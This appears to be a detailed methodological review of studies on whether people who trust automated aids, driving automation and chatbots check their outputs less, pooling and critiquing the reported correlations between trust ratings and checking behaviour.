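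Looks at the tablet could indicate more trust or less, depending on whether the researcher counts them as checks on the automation. The tablet displayed the speed limit, any roadworks or traffic jams ahead, and whether the car's perception of its surroundings was excellent, medium or poor. Cai and colleagues treat looks at it as attention to a secondary task, so more looks would indicate more trust. But a driver who wants to know how well the car is detecting its surroundings would also look at the tablet. Those looks would be display sampling, which would indicate less trust.

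Drivers looked at the tablet for longer periods when the car was driving. This could mean that they had relaxed, or that they were supervising the car through the tablet, which showed information about it. Glances through the windscreen are similarly ambiguous because Cai and colleagues grouped the road with the landscape on either side, so a glance at a field counts the same as a glance at the lane ahead.

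Researchers at the Technical University of Munich ran two simulator studies of Level 2 driving in 2024. Forty-five people each drove an urban commuting route five times, with a day or two between drives. The car had a tablet with videos and a quiz, but the researchers reminded drivers before each trip that they were responsible for monitoring the system and the surroundings. The car also warned drivers if they looked away from the road for more than 5 seconds at a stretch, or for a total of 10 seconds in any 30.

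For 22 of the drivers, the car worked without fault until the last trip. For the other 23, it reached its limits five times per trip and asked them to take over with 4 seconds' notice. This second group reported less trust and spent more time looking at the instrument cluster, which showed whether the automation was on. But both groups looked away from the road for about the same share of the time, around 20% (*p* = 0.66).

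Lower trust went with more looking at the instruments but not with more looking at the road. The warnings may be part of the reason. They went off if a driver looked away for more than a third of any half-minute, which kept everyone's eyes on the road and limited how much difference trust could make. Time spent looking at the road is also a poor measure of checking, because a look at the instrument cluster counts as time off the road. If a distrustful driver shifts her glances from the quiz to the cluster, her total stays the same.

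Another possible cause of the extra looks at the cluster is that the requests to take over appeared there as text, which gave the second group more to read.

Trust and gaze didn't change together much over the five trips either. In the group with the faultless car, trust rose a little during the early trips, fell between them and then levelled off. The share of time drivers looked away from the road showed no reliable change. Individual glances away seemed to get longer, but the researchers did not test that trend statistically.

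On the last trip, the car ignored a 10 km/h speed limit and a construction barrier in its lane without giving any warning. The drivers who had experienced the car's limits reacted sooner, and one of the 23 hit the barrier, compared with two of the 22 in the other group. Both groups had spent equal shares of time looking away from the road, so that measure didn't capture what made one group readier to step in. The difference might have come from lower trust, more attention to the instruments, or recent practice at taking over.

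The Munich analysis compares group and trip averages, so it can't show whether the more trusting drivers within a group looked at the road less. Correlating trust with gaze within each driver would need more frequent ratings. *TRUCE-AV* (2025) describes a dataset with such ratings. People in a simulator switched the car to fully autonomous driving and rated their trust after each driving event or uneventful stretch, ten times on the first drive and seven on the second. Software estimated their gaze direction from video of their faces 25 times a second.

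With 17 ratings per person, a researcher can test whether a driver looks at the road more after an event that lowered her trust. One driver's data would rarely be enough, since a correlation over 17 points has to exceed 0.48 in absolute value to be significant, but combining the within-person results of many drivers would give a much more precise estimate. The ratings interfere with the gaze data because each request appeared on the console while the car kept driving, so the driver had to look away from the road to answer. An analysis would need to leave those seconds out.

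## Do people who report more trust open the raw data less often?

Clicks on a decision aid's raw data are easier to interpret than a driver's glances through the windscreen, because a click log shows what the user opened, when, and whether that data could have confirmed the aid's advice.

The results only modestly support the idea that people who trust an aid more check it less. In an experiment that recorded both trust ratings and raw-data access, students who saw the aid make an early mistake trusted it less than other students and opened slightly more of the data. Their trust then recovered, but they kept checking as much as before. Two other studies report coefficients of +0.35 and −0.54 for trust and behaviour, but both measured behaviour partly or wholly by how often people disagreed with the aid, which isn't the same as how often they checked it.

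### A space capsule with hidden readings

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulation called AutoCAMS, in which an operator looks after the life-support system of a space capsule. The system keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in range by itself until something breaks, such as a valve that sticks open. A fault then unfolds like this:

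1. A master alarm lights up, a clock starts running, and the aid displays a diagnosis.
2. The operator can accept the diagnosis or look at the evidence first. To see a reading, she clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph. The reading appears for 10 seconds and then disappears.
3. She sends a repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds, and until it is complete she has to keep the subsystem stable by hand, unless she has the most automated version of the aid, which does this for her.
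4. If the order was right, the alarm turns green. If it was wrong, the alarm stays red and the manual work continues until she finds the correct repair.

She also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that pops up about twice a minute, so checking leaves her less time for other tasks.

Each fault has its own symptoms. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses, though for the most complex faults the operator also has to adjust the system and see how it responds. The researchers worked out in advance which steps each diagnosis requires. The checking score for a fault is then

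score = necessary steps taken before the repair order / necessary steps.

Suppose the aid reports a leaking valve and three readings would show whether the valve is leaking. An operator who opens two of them, plus the temperature graph, scores 2/3. The temperature graph doesn't count because it is irrelevant to the leak.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey introduced this method in 2008, according to Manzey and colleagues. It provides the kind of standard for sufficient checking that Moray and Inagaki called for. The score is the share of the necessary information that an operator opened before accepting a diagnosis, so a score of 0.5 means she opened half of it.

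The score still depends on which readings the researcher counts. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues calculated one score from the necessary readings and another from all the relevant ones, which also included useful but inessential readings. The 42 students who had an aid opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this figure did not change reliably over three 40-minute blocks, but the share of relevant readings they opened fell. If an operator opens all six relevant readings in the first block and only the three necessary ones in the last, her score for relevant readings drops by half while her score for necessary readings stays at 100%. Manzey and colleagues interpret the decline as people learning which readings they could skip, which seems right, but a researcher who scored only the relevant readings might have attributed it to growing trust.

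### Trust recovered and checking stayed put

Manzey and colleagues asked for trust ratings in their second experiment but not their first. They told 88 engineering students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The students rated their trust in the aid on a 10-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end of the session. The researchers hid this question among 17 others so the students would not guess its purpose.

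The comparison over time involves two groups of about 22 students, who each worked through four blocks. For both groups, the aid correctly diagnosed 20 faults and misdiagnosed one at the end. For one group, it also misdiagnosed the first fault.

| | No early error | Early error |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after training | Fairly high | Fairly high |
| Trust after block 1 | Higher | Much lower |
| Trust after blocks 2 and 3 | Higher still | Recovering, but below the other group |
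| Trust after the error at the end | Sharp fall, to slightly below the starting level | Another fall, smaller than the first |
| Necessary data opened, average of all four blocks | 92.0% | 97.4% |

The group that had seen an early error trusted the aid less and checked it more. The difference in checking was statistically significant (*p* < 0.02) but small. If the average diagnosis needed three readings, 20 diagnoses needed 60 readings. Students who had not seen an early error skipped about five of these in two hours, compared with one or two for students who had.

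Contrary to the expected pattern, checking showed no reliable decline as trust rose over the first three blocks in the group without an early error. In the other group, trust rose again but checking stayed near 97%. Manzey and colleagues concluded that a failure of the aid affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust ratings.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already drawn this conclusion from the same 88 students in *Misuse of automation* (2010), so the two papers count as one experiment. Their tests found no sign that checking changed from block to block, or that any change differed between groups. With so few students in each group, the tests could have missed a small decline. The checking scores were also close to their maximum, which left little variation for trust ratings to correlate with.

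The students may have kept checking because they still had good reason to. A student with an early error had seen one wrong diagnosis in six after the first block, but only one in 16 after the third. Her estimate of *p*, the probability of an error, should therefore have fallen, and she could reasonably have trusted the aid more. But checking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *c*, so she should have continued to check as long as the loss from a wrong repair (*L*) was more than 16 times the burden of a check (*c*). Her trust could recover considerably before checking stopped being worthwhile.

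Habit is another possible explanation. A student who routinely opens three readings after every alarm may keep doing so even if her reported trust in the aid changes. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Because it ended with the last error, it also can't show whether the students whose trust collapsed at that point would have started to check more.

Manzey and colleagues report group averages but not the correlation between individual students' trust and checking. Based on their test statistics, having seen an early error correlates at about −0.32 with a student's average trust rating and +0.37 with her average checking score. If trust and checking were unrelated among students with the same experience, the difference between the groups would still produce a correlation across all the students equal to the product of these figures, about −0.12. With 44 students, a correlation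 has to exceed 0.30 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so a researcher who had only correlated the two measures might well have found no significant relationship, even though the early error changed both.

### Opening a reading without taking it in

The score counts a reading as checked once the operator has opened it, even if the operator then accepts a diagnosis that the reading contradicts. Each AutoCAMS experiment ended with a wrong diagnosis from the aid. In the first experiment, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of the 18 had opened every reading that contradicted it. In the second, 11 of the 88 students accepted it, and five of those had opened all the contradicting readings. Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis would therefore count as perfect checkers on that fault.

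Manzey and colleagues stopped the second simulation as soon as the students made their decision and asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five who had opened everything could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, but the reading they had opened was much lower. Among the 77 students who caught the error, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

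In the first experiment, students who caught the error and students who missed it spent similar amounts of time on each reading while the aid was right. When the readings conflicted with the diagnosis, those who caught the error spent longer on each reading, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. If trust makes people look less carefully rather than less often, counting the readings they open won't show the effect.

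Checking scores distinguish careful users from careless ones better when people vary more in how many readings they open. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 23 students on an earlier version of AutoCAMS. The students opened an average of only 60% of the relevant readings, and 74% accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end. Over the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, those who later caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who later missed it. That spread is large enough to reveal a correlation with trust, if there is one. But Bahner and colleagues took all their measures from the log files and collected no trust ratings, so their data can't show whether the thorough checkers trusted the aid less.

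Their experiment shows that people can check one function of an aid more without checking another more. During training, the aid failed to raise an alarm for two of ten faults in one group of students, while the other group was only told that failures might occur. In the two minutes before a later fault, when no alarm was showing, the first group opened about 19 readings a minute and the second about 14. After an alarm, the two groups checked the aid's diagnoses equally thoroughly. Apparently, the missed alarms had not given the first group a reason to doubt the diagnoses.

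A single question about trust in "the aid" could hide this difference. Missed alarms might lower a student's rating, but a researcher who counted only the readings the student opened after alarms would find that lower trust had no effect. A question about the diagnoses would match that count better.

### A score that combines checking and agreement

Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, report a correlation between trust and behaviour. They asked people without diabetes to imagine having it and to answer 30 questions about managing it. Thirty participants had no aid. The other 60, half of them students and half aged 64 or over, had a simulated smartphone app that suggested answers. The app was right on 20 of the 30 questions and made its first error on the eighth.

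The user could agree with the suggestion, disagree with it, or "peek" at the other possible answers before deciding. A peek used up 30 seconds, to represent the time it takes to ask a friend or doctor. Younger users had two minutes for each question, and older users had four. Slow answers also earned fewer points.

After each answer, users rated their trust in the aid from 1 to 7. Pak and colleagues also gave each answer a behavioural score:

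| What the user did | Score |
|---|---|
| Disagreed without peeking | 1 |
| Peeked, then disagreed | 2 |
| Peeked, then agreed | 3 |
| Agreed without peeking | 4 |

The score correlated with trust ratings at *r* = +0.35. A higher score means more trusting behaviour, so a positive correlation is expected if trusting users check less. The two measures share about 12% of their variance. Pak and colleagues don't say whether they used each person's average or individual answers. If they used averages from 60 people, the 95% interval runs from +0.11 to +0.55.

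The correlation can't show whether trusting users peeked less, because the score combines peeking with agreement. For example, a user who never peeks, agrees with 20 suggestions (4 points each) and disagrees with 10 (1 point each) averages 3 points. A user who peeks at all 30 questions and then always agrees (3 points each) has the same average.

The average scores ranged from 2.98 to 3.34 across the four groups of users with an aid, which is compatible with almost any amount of peeking. If nobody had peeked, these scores would mean that users agreed with 66% to 78% of the suggestions. Pak and colleagues don't report how often people peeked, but it may have been rare because peeking carried a 30-second penalty. In that case, the +0.35 is mostly a correlation between trust and dependence, which matters when pooling it with correlations for monitoring.

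Users could also see the three other answers without the 30-second penalty by clicking "disagree", and then choose from all four. A user who did this just to see the alternatives would still receive a 1, the score for no trust at all. The scenario on the screen contained all the information needed to answer the question, so the most useful check was to read it closely and compare it with the aid's suggestion, but the log did not record this.

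The timing of the rating may also have strengthened the correlation. Users rated their trust right after agreeing or disagreeing with a suggestion, before they learned whether they were right. A person who has just rejected a suggestion may give a low rating to be consistent.

Trust ratings and behaviour did come apart in one comparison. For half of the users with an aid, the app displayed a picture of gears, and for the other half, a photograph of a smiling young doctor. The averages were:

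| Users | Picture | Trust rating (1–7) | Behavioural score (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | Gears | 4.46 | 2.98 |
| Younger | Doctor | 5.40 | 3.29 |
| Older | Gears | 5.20 | 3.09 |
| Older | Doctor | 5.12 | 3.34 |

Younger users rated the aid with the doctor's photograph as more trustworthy and also behaved more trustingly. Older users rated both versions about the same, but their behavioural scores rose almost as much as younger users' scores. The photograph seems to have changed how older users behaved without changing how much trust they reported.

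Users with an aid got between 62% and 66% of the questions right, compared with about half for people without one. They would have got 67% right by accepting every suggestion, so on average they gained nothing by opening the raw data and disagreeing with the aid. A user who seldom checked this aid therefore wasn't necessarily complacent, even though it was wrong a third of the time.

### Disagreement as a measure of monitoring

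The strongest association comes from a master's thesis, *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (Drzakowski, 2005), in which 253 students screened X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They had 20 minutes to decide whether to search or clear each bag, and could get advice from an automated weapon detector. They gained 100 points for each weapon they found and lost 100 for each one they missed.

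Students who could choose whether to switch on the detector seldom did, which left few decisions to analyse. Drzakowski therefore had the detector scan every bag automatically for 124 of the students, and her results on monitoring come from these students.

Drzakowski concludes that people with more trust monitored the detector less. Her coefficients for monitoring are negative, although her abstract describes trust as having positive effects on both use and monitoring. She measured monitoring as the share of all bags on which the student went against the detector's advice, and also as the share of the detector's errors on which the student did so, which she calls correct disagreements.

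The table gives the standardised regression coefficients for trust, with approximate 95% intervals from Fisher's method. The coefficients approximate correlations because the only other predictor, the students' confidence in their own ability, added almost nothing.

| Trust rating | All disagreements | Correct disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | −0.12 (−0.29 to +0.06) | −0.15 (−0.32 to +0.03) |
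| After the task | −0.54 (−0.65 to −0.40) | −0.36 (−0.50 to −0.20) |

Disagreement is clearly related to trust after the task but not to trust before it. This is a problem for the view that trust made people monitor less, because only the earlier rating was taken before they acted. The students learned after each bag whether their decision had been right, so those who correctly overruled the detector saw it make a mistake and had reason to rate it lower at the end. Trust can also change during a task, so the earlier rating may have been out of date by the tenth minute. Several ratings during the 20 minutes would have helped distinguish these explanations.

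The two ratings also used different questions. Before the task, students rated general statements, such as whether they could depend on the detector. Later, they rated whether it had usually given the right recommendation and whether they were willing to let it make decisions. A student who had overruled the detector on a third of the bags would find it hard to agree with either statement, so part of the −0.54 probably comes from the wording.

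Another reason for caution is that the detector was right 85% of the time for some students and 65% for others. A student who ignores the detector and judges 75% of bags correctly, with errors unrelated to the detector's, will disagree with the better detector on 0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75 = 32.5% of bags and with the worse one on 42.5%. The worse detector would probably also get lower trust ratings. Trust and disagreement would then be negatively correlated across students even if none of them considered the detector's advice.

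Correct disagreements avoid this problem, because the student in the example would catch 75% of either detector's errors. The coefficient for trust after the task is closer to zero for this measure (−0.36 instead of −0.54) but still clearly negative, so the detector's accuracy doesn't explain the whole association.

But even correct disagreements measure the outcome of checking rather than how often people check. If a student examines every image carefully and agrees with the detector whenever it is right, her disagreements show only her checks of the bags it got wrong. If she looks carefully but fails to recognise a knife, that check doesn't count either. The image also stayed on the screen during the five seconds the detector took to scan it, and Drzakowski notes that students had little to do but look at it. They may all have checked about equally often and differed mainly in whether they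 followed their own judgement or the detector's.

General attitude to automation did not predict disagreement. In Drzakowski's sample of 124 people, scores on Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman's complacency potential questionnaire correlated at 0.00 with all disagreements and −0.06 with correct ones. The questionnaire's items did not correlate well with one another, which would weaken any correlation with disagreement, but these results are about as close to zero as one could expect from a sample of that size.

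Trust before the task did predict whether students used the detector when they had a choice. The coefficient was +0.32 (interval +0.16 to +0.47) for the 129 students in that version of the experiment. This is larger than either coefficient for disagreement, but with samples of this size the difference could be due to chance.

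## Do people who trust chatbots check their answers less?

The diagnostic aids in AutoCAMS drew on a fixed set of readings, so researchers could list in advance which ones a careful operator should open. No such list exists for chatbots. Users also do most of their checking outside the chatbot's window, for instance by searching the web or asking another chatbot.

There is little evidence on whether people who trust chatbots check their answers less, and it is mixed. A survey of frequent users found no detectable correlation between trust and reported checking. An experiment that logged the web pages people visited found a fairly strong negative correlation, perhaps −0.45, but participants rated their trust only after checking. Very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to have both asked participants to rate their trust and logged their checking, and those experiments logged people looking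 up facts, not recomputing results or running tests on code.

### A survey that found no link

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, two-thirds of whom used a chatbot daily. About 70% were students, and three-quarters came from computing or engineering. On a five-point scale, they rated their agreement with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". Pyae correlated the two answers for the whole sample and for two smaller ones:

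| Sample | People | *r* (95% interval) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 153 | +0.01 (−0.15 to +0.17) | −0.08 |
| Without minors and non-users | 146 | −0.03 (−0.19 to +0.13) | – |
| Without people who gave identical answers throughout | 148 | −0.12 (−0.28 to +0.04) | −0.15 |

A rank correlation uses only the order of the answers, so extreme answers influence it less. None of these figures differs significantly from zero, though the last rank correlation is close to significant (*p* = 0.06).

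In the full sample, the interval for the correlation between trust and reported checking goes no lower than −0.15, so an inverse relationship would account for at most about 2% of the variance in checking. This would rule out even the weak correlations of about −0.26 in Hergeth's study of drivers. Without the five people who gave identical answers, the interval extends to −0.28, or 8% of the variance, and no longer rules out correlations like Hergeth's.

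Five people can shift the result this much because each gave the same answer to every question. Someone who chooses 1 throughout reports very little trust and very little checking, whereas an inverse link would pair low trust with frequent checking. One such person adds about 0.05 to the correlation in this sample, and someone who always chooses 5 adds about 0.02. The result without these five is probably the better estimate, since few people would sincerely give the same answer to ten different questions.

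Pyae concludes that the survey rules out a moderate inverse link between trust and checking, but not a small one. This seems right for the full sample and slightly too strong for the screened one. If the true correlation is −0.12, a survey needs about 540 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Single-question measures are also imprecise, which tends to weaken correlations. A link confined to people with very high or very low trust would be hard to detect because 47% of the sample chose the midpoint for trust.

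Pyae did not observe any checking, and students rated their agreement with a statement instead of reporting how many answers they checked, so a student who checks half of the answers and one who checks them all could both choose 4. Checking also depends on what people use a chatbot for. When asked separately what they always verify, 68% chose factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. Someone who mostly wants story ideas may check little whether or not she trusts the chatbot's facts.

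### Checking an answer and changing it

Pyae distinguishes checking, which leaves an answer as it is, from three ways of intervening: asking the chatbot to refine its answer, correcting its mistakes, and approving its actions before it carries them out. The correlations were:

| Reported behaviour | With trust | With trust (rank) | With satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | +0.01 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
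| Refining | +0.23 | +0.13 | +0.48 |
| Correcting | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.38 |
| Approving | +0.19 | +0.14 | +0.39 |

If anything, people with more trust intervened slightly more. The evidence is weak, because none of the rank correlations with trust is significant and the five people with identical answers probably raised the ordinary correlations here too. The items also differ in that the one on refining measures whether people do it often, while the one on correcting measures whether they feel comfortable doing it.

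Satisfaction could explain the positive correlations. It correlates with trust at +0.50 and with refining answers at +0.48. If satisfaction were the only link between trust and refining, the two would correlate at 0.50 × 0.48 = +0.24, close to the measured +0.23. The same calculation gives about +0.19 for correcting and approving, also close to the measured figures. For checking, it gives +0.11, but Pyae found only +0.01. Among equally satisfied users, those with more trust may therefore check a little less, with a correlation of about −0.11.

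An experiment in *PaperTrail* (2026) measured a different kind of intervention, editing the model's text, and found the opposite relationship to Pyae's. With an ordinary interface, people who trusted the language model more edited its text less (a correlation of 0.57 between trust and leaving the text alone). When the interface also showed evidence for the model's claims, trust and editing no longer correlated significantly. These results don't necessarily contradict Pyae's, because a trusting user may ask the chatbot to improve a paragraph that a distrustful user would rewrite herself.

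Pyae interprets checking as a routine, like proofreading, that people carry out whether or not they trust the source. One participant wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot's response if it had all the necessary data, but always checked it anyway. A routine would explain how someone can agree with both statements in the survey. It doesn't explain why only some people have the routine, and low trust could be one reason.

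### Logging the pages people visit

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) observed what users did rather than asking them about it. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's prepared answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could send the chatbot more messages or look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they opened. Afterwards, they rated four statements about chatbots in general, such as "I can trust AI chatbots", from 1 to 7.

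Checking varied mostly between people. Eighty-two participants visited at least one ordinary web page for every question, and 63 never visited one. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to checking. This would be expected if checking is a routine, but people who checked routinely tended to trust chatbots less.

Yazan and colleagues used logistic regression to predict the odds that a person visits a page. For ordinary web pages, the coefficient for trust was −2.72, so among people who are alike in every other tendency to check, a trust rating one standard deviation higher lowers the odds by a factor of *e*^2.72, or about 15. The difference averaged over everyone is smaller because those other tendencies vary a great deal. On average, people with average trust would visit an ordinary page for about 57% of the questions, and people one standard deviation above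 the average for about 37%.

The coefficient, *b*, also converts roughly into a correlation between trust and a person's underlying tendency to check. If σ² is the variance between people that the regression leaves unexplained,

*r* ≈ *b* / √(*b*² + σ²).

For ordinary web pages σ² is 28.5, which gives −0.45. The results for all three behaviours are:

| Behaviour | Coefficient for trust | Approximate *r* (95% interval) |
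|---|---|---|
| Visiting ordinary web pages | −2.72 | −0.45 (−0.57 to −0.31) |
| Visiting other AI sources | −1.18 | −0.24 (−0.38 to −0.08) |
| Sending the chatbot a message | +0.99 | +0.21 (+0.02 to +0.38) |

These correlations are rough because the regression assumes that people's tendency to check follows a bell curve, which fits poorly when most people either always check or never do.

Trust therefore accounts for about 20% of the differences in how much people visited ordinary web pages, much more than is consistent with Pyae's survey. However, it accounts for only about 6% of the differences in their use of other AI sources, and people with more trust were more likely to send the chatbot another message. Some of those messages may have been checks, such as requests for a source. Messages and page visits relate to trust in opposite directions, so a researcher who counted them together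 might find a weak correlation or none.

### Did checking lower the ratings?

Yazan and colleagues call their trust score prior trust, but they collected it after the task. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so a participant who looked them up could find up to three errors before rating chatbots. One participant wrote that they "were mostly wrong". The negative correlation could therefore arise partly because checking reduced trust. In Drzakowski's luggage-screening experiment, only trust ratings collected after the task were clearly related to disagreement with the detector.

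Some evidence counts against this explanation. In a regression that also included trust, people who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, which suggests that many visits did not expose the chatbot's errors. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict. But a search that turns up conflicting answers could still make someone doubt the chatbot, even if she never learns which is right. A trust rating taken before the first question would have been much better evidence.

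The error rate was also unusual. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier language models had got wrong, but current models answered most of them correctly, so they wrote five of the six questions themselves. If a chatbot were right nearly every time, people who checked its answers would find far fewer reasons to lower their ratings.

Who ended up in the sample may have affected the correlation in either direction. Most people who started the survey dropped out after the introduction, which Yazan and colleagues attribute mainly to the browser extension. They also excluded people who always agreed with the chatbot and finished in under five minutes. Some of these people were probably inattentive, but others may have trusted the chatbot and seen no need to check, and including those users would have strengthened the correlation.

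### Hovering over citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a website that used GPT-4 ten questions of their own. Some answers came with one or five numbered citations. Participants could see a source's web address by moving the mouse over its number, which the researchers counted as a check. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each answer, so the study didn't rely on a single score from the end of the session.

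People checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Lower trust went with more checking, with a regression coefficient for trust of −0.058 (standard error 0.010). Ding and colleagues say they coded each answer as checked or not, but the coefficient of 0.42 for having citations suggests that they counted hovers. It is too large for a yes-or-no outcome if people checked only 10% of the cited answers. If so, one more point of trust went with about 0.06 fewer hovers per answer.

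The coefficient is highly significant but corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.10, or 1% of the variance. The regression apparently included answers without citations, which nobody could check, and this would tend to weaken the link. Hovering over a citation is also a very light check, and some hovers may have been accidental. With five citations, 58% of participants hovered at least once, compared with 25% with one citation. They may have been more curious, or the extra citations may just have made accidental hovers more likely.

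Even the significance is doubtful, because the regression treats ten answers from one person as independent. The same regression found that participants who received citations to random, irrelevant pages gave trust ratings 0.27 points lower on average. But random and relevant citations looked identical unless someone hovered over them, and people checked only about one in ten answers. Hovering could explain the whole difference only if the checked answers scored almost 3 points lower, but they averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations. The 0.27 points probably reflect chance differences between the two groups of people, which the regression wrongly treated as a reliable effect. It could be overstating the evidence for a link between trust and checking in the same way.

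Ding and colleagues describe their result as a decrease in trust when people checked. But some participants may have hovered over the citation because they already doubted the answer, and given it a low trust rating for the same reason. The researchers found no significant change in the ratings of later answers after a check, even when the citation was random. Seeing an irrelevant source apparently didn't make people trust the website less from then on.

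Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, used a far larger sample but a cruder measure. They showed Americans AI-generated search results on nine topics and collected 36,765 trust ratings. Each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale went with 1.1 seconds less time on the page and 0.11 more clicks. The shorter time fits the idea that people who trust more check less. The extra clicks would contradict it if they were checks, but participants also had to click to answer the rating questions on the same page, and most saw no links to sources. Both correlations are statistically significant but only about 0.03 in size, so they are weak evidence about checking.

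### Less checking without more trust

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that changing how a language model's answers look can reduce checking without changing trust. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. Participants could click on links in the answer or use a search panel, and the researchers logged both. Three of the four groups also saw how uncertain the model was about either the whole answer, each step in its reasoning or each word.

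The group that saw the uncertainty of each reasoning step checked less than the group that saw no uncertainty. Link clicks fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question and searches from 0.34 to 0.25. But neither average confidence in the model's answers (3.58 out of 5 without the uncertainty display, 3.44 with it) nor trust ratings at the end differed significantly. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the display as a substitute for looking things up. If so, they may have been checking answers by examining the reasoning on the screen, which the log did not record.

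Confidence could also change without a reliable change in checking. In the group with no uncertainty display, average confidence in the model was 4.20 when its answer was right and 2.80 when it was wrong, yet people did not check wrong answers significantly more often. The group that saw each reasoning step did check wrong answers significantly more often. Since participants rated their confidence after any checking, some of the drop may have come from what they found.

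Each participant rated confidence eight times, so Villavicencio and colleagues could have tested whether a person checks less when she is more confident. They compare averages between groups and between right and wrong answers, but do not report that within-person correlation.

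## How strong is the link when studies are pooled?

Most experiments on trust and checking are too small to give a precise correlation, so averaging them would help. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the published correlations and found that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. The first chapter of Patton's 2023 dissertation, evidently an earlier version of that review, gives the average correlations. Trust correlated with dependence at +0.15 and with monitoring at −0.14, or −0.31 after she left out one study.

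The best-known pooled estimate of how trust relates to checking is −0.31, which is probably about right, although it comes from only 41 people. The −0.14 figure results from a sign error.

### What the review collected

Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting. She kept peer-reviewed papers that measured trust with a questionnaire, at any point in the study, and recorded how often people used the automation or agreed with it. Her search terms paired "trust" with "dependence", "compliance" and "reliance", but did not include monitoring, eye tracking or verification. She therefore found monitoring studies only when they also matched the terms she used, and would probably have found more by searching for checking directly.

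For dependence she found 25 correlations in ten papers. They can be grouped by the behaviour measured:

| Behaviour | Number of correlations | Range | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 10 | −0.22 to +0.45 | +0.13 |
| Reliance | 9 | +0.11 to +0.47 | +0.21 |
| Use of the automation | 6 | −0.23 to +0.71 | +0.07 |
| All | 25 | −0.23 to +0.71 | +0.15 |

A correlation of +0.15 means that trust accounts for about 2% of the variance in dependence. Reliance, which means assuming all is well when the system gives no alert, is the kind of dependence most similar to not checking, and all nine of its correlations with trust are positive. But those nine correlations come from only five papers, and the difference between +0.21 and +0.13 could easily be chance.

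The average correlation depends on how the studies are weighted. Patton calls the +0.15 a weighted average, but it matches the plain mean, in which six operators in the pasteurisation plant count as much as a sample of 360. Without the operators' correlation of +0.71, the mean falls to +0.12. Weighting each correlation by its number of subjects gives +0.16, but half the weight then goes to a 2020 study by Chien and colleagues. That study contributes two correlations from 360 people and three from groups of 120, which are probably the same 360 people divided up. Averaging within each paper and then across the ten papers gives +0.23. The correlation is weak by all of these methods, though it could be about 50% larger than the published figure.

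The 25 correlations also vary more than they would by chance. If they are treated as independent, sampling error accounts for only about a third of their weighted variance. The remaining variance suggests that the true correlation differs between settings, in which case no single average describes them all.

### Four monitoring correlations from three papers

The dissertation lists only four correlations between trust and monitoring. Two are from Hergeth, who compared 35 drivers' glances with their dispositional trust (−0.25) and situational trust (−0.27). The third is Muir and Moray's −0.41, for which Patton lists six subjects. The fourth is the +0.35 that Pak and colleagues found for users of a diabetes app.

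The +0.35 has the wrong sign for this list. Patton labels it "peeking", and a positive correlation between trust and peeking would mean that trusting users looked at the other possible answers more often. But Pak's score goes up as behaviour becomes more trusting, so if it measures checking at all, a high score means less of it. To average it with the glance data, one has to reverse the sign:

| Treatment of Pak's correlation | Plain mean | Mean weighted by listed subjects |
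|---|---|---|
| Entered as +0.35, as in the dissertation | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Left out | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Entered as −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.30 |

With the sign error, the weighted average almost disappears. Once it is corrected, it hardly matters whether the study is included.

Patton suspected that this study was different. She argued that clicking to reveal information and then making sense of it takes much more effort than glancing at a display, and she repeated the calculation without the study. Her conclusions rest on the resulting −0.31, so the error has little effect on them. However, the sign error produced most of the contrast she was trying to explain. With the sign reversed, the app score and the glances have similar correlations with trust.

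There is still a good reason to leave out Pak's study. Its score mixes peeking with agreement, so the correlation may mostly reflect dependence and belong with the other 25. The dissertation also lists the wrong number of subjects, 45 instead of the 60 who had the app. The 45 is the size of one age group and includes 15 people who had no app to trust.

### How precise is the monitoring average?

The usual way to pool correlations is to convert each one to Fisher's *z*, weight it by *n* − 3, and average:

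z̄ = Σ(*n* − 3)*z* / Σ(*n* − 3), with a standard error of 1/√Σ(*n* − 3).

Hergeth's two correlations come from the same drivers, so they should count as one result. They average −0.26 and have a weight of 32, while Muir and Moray's six operators have a weight of 3. The pooled correlation is −0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.55 to +0.05.

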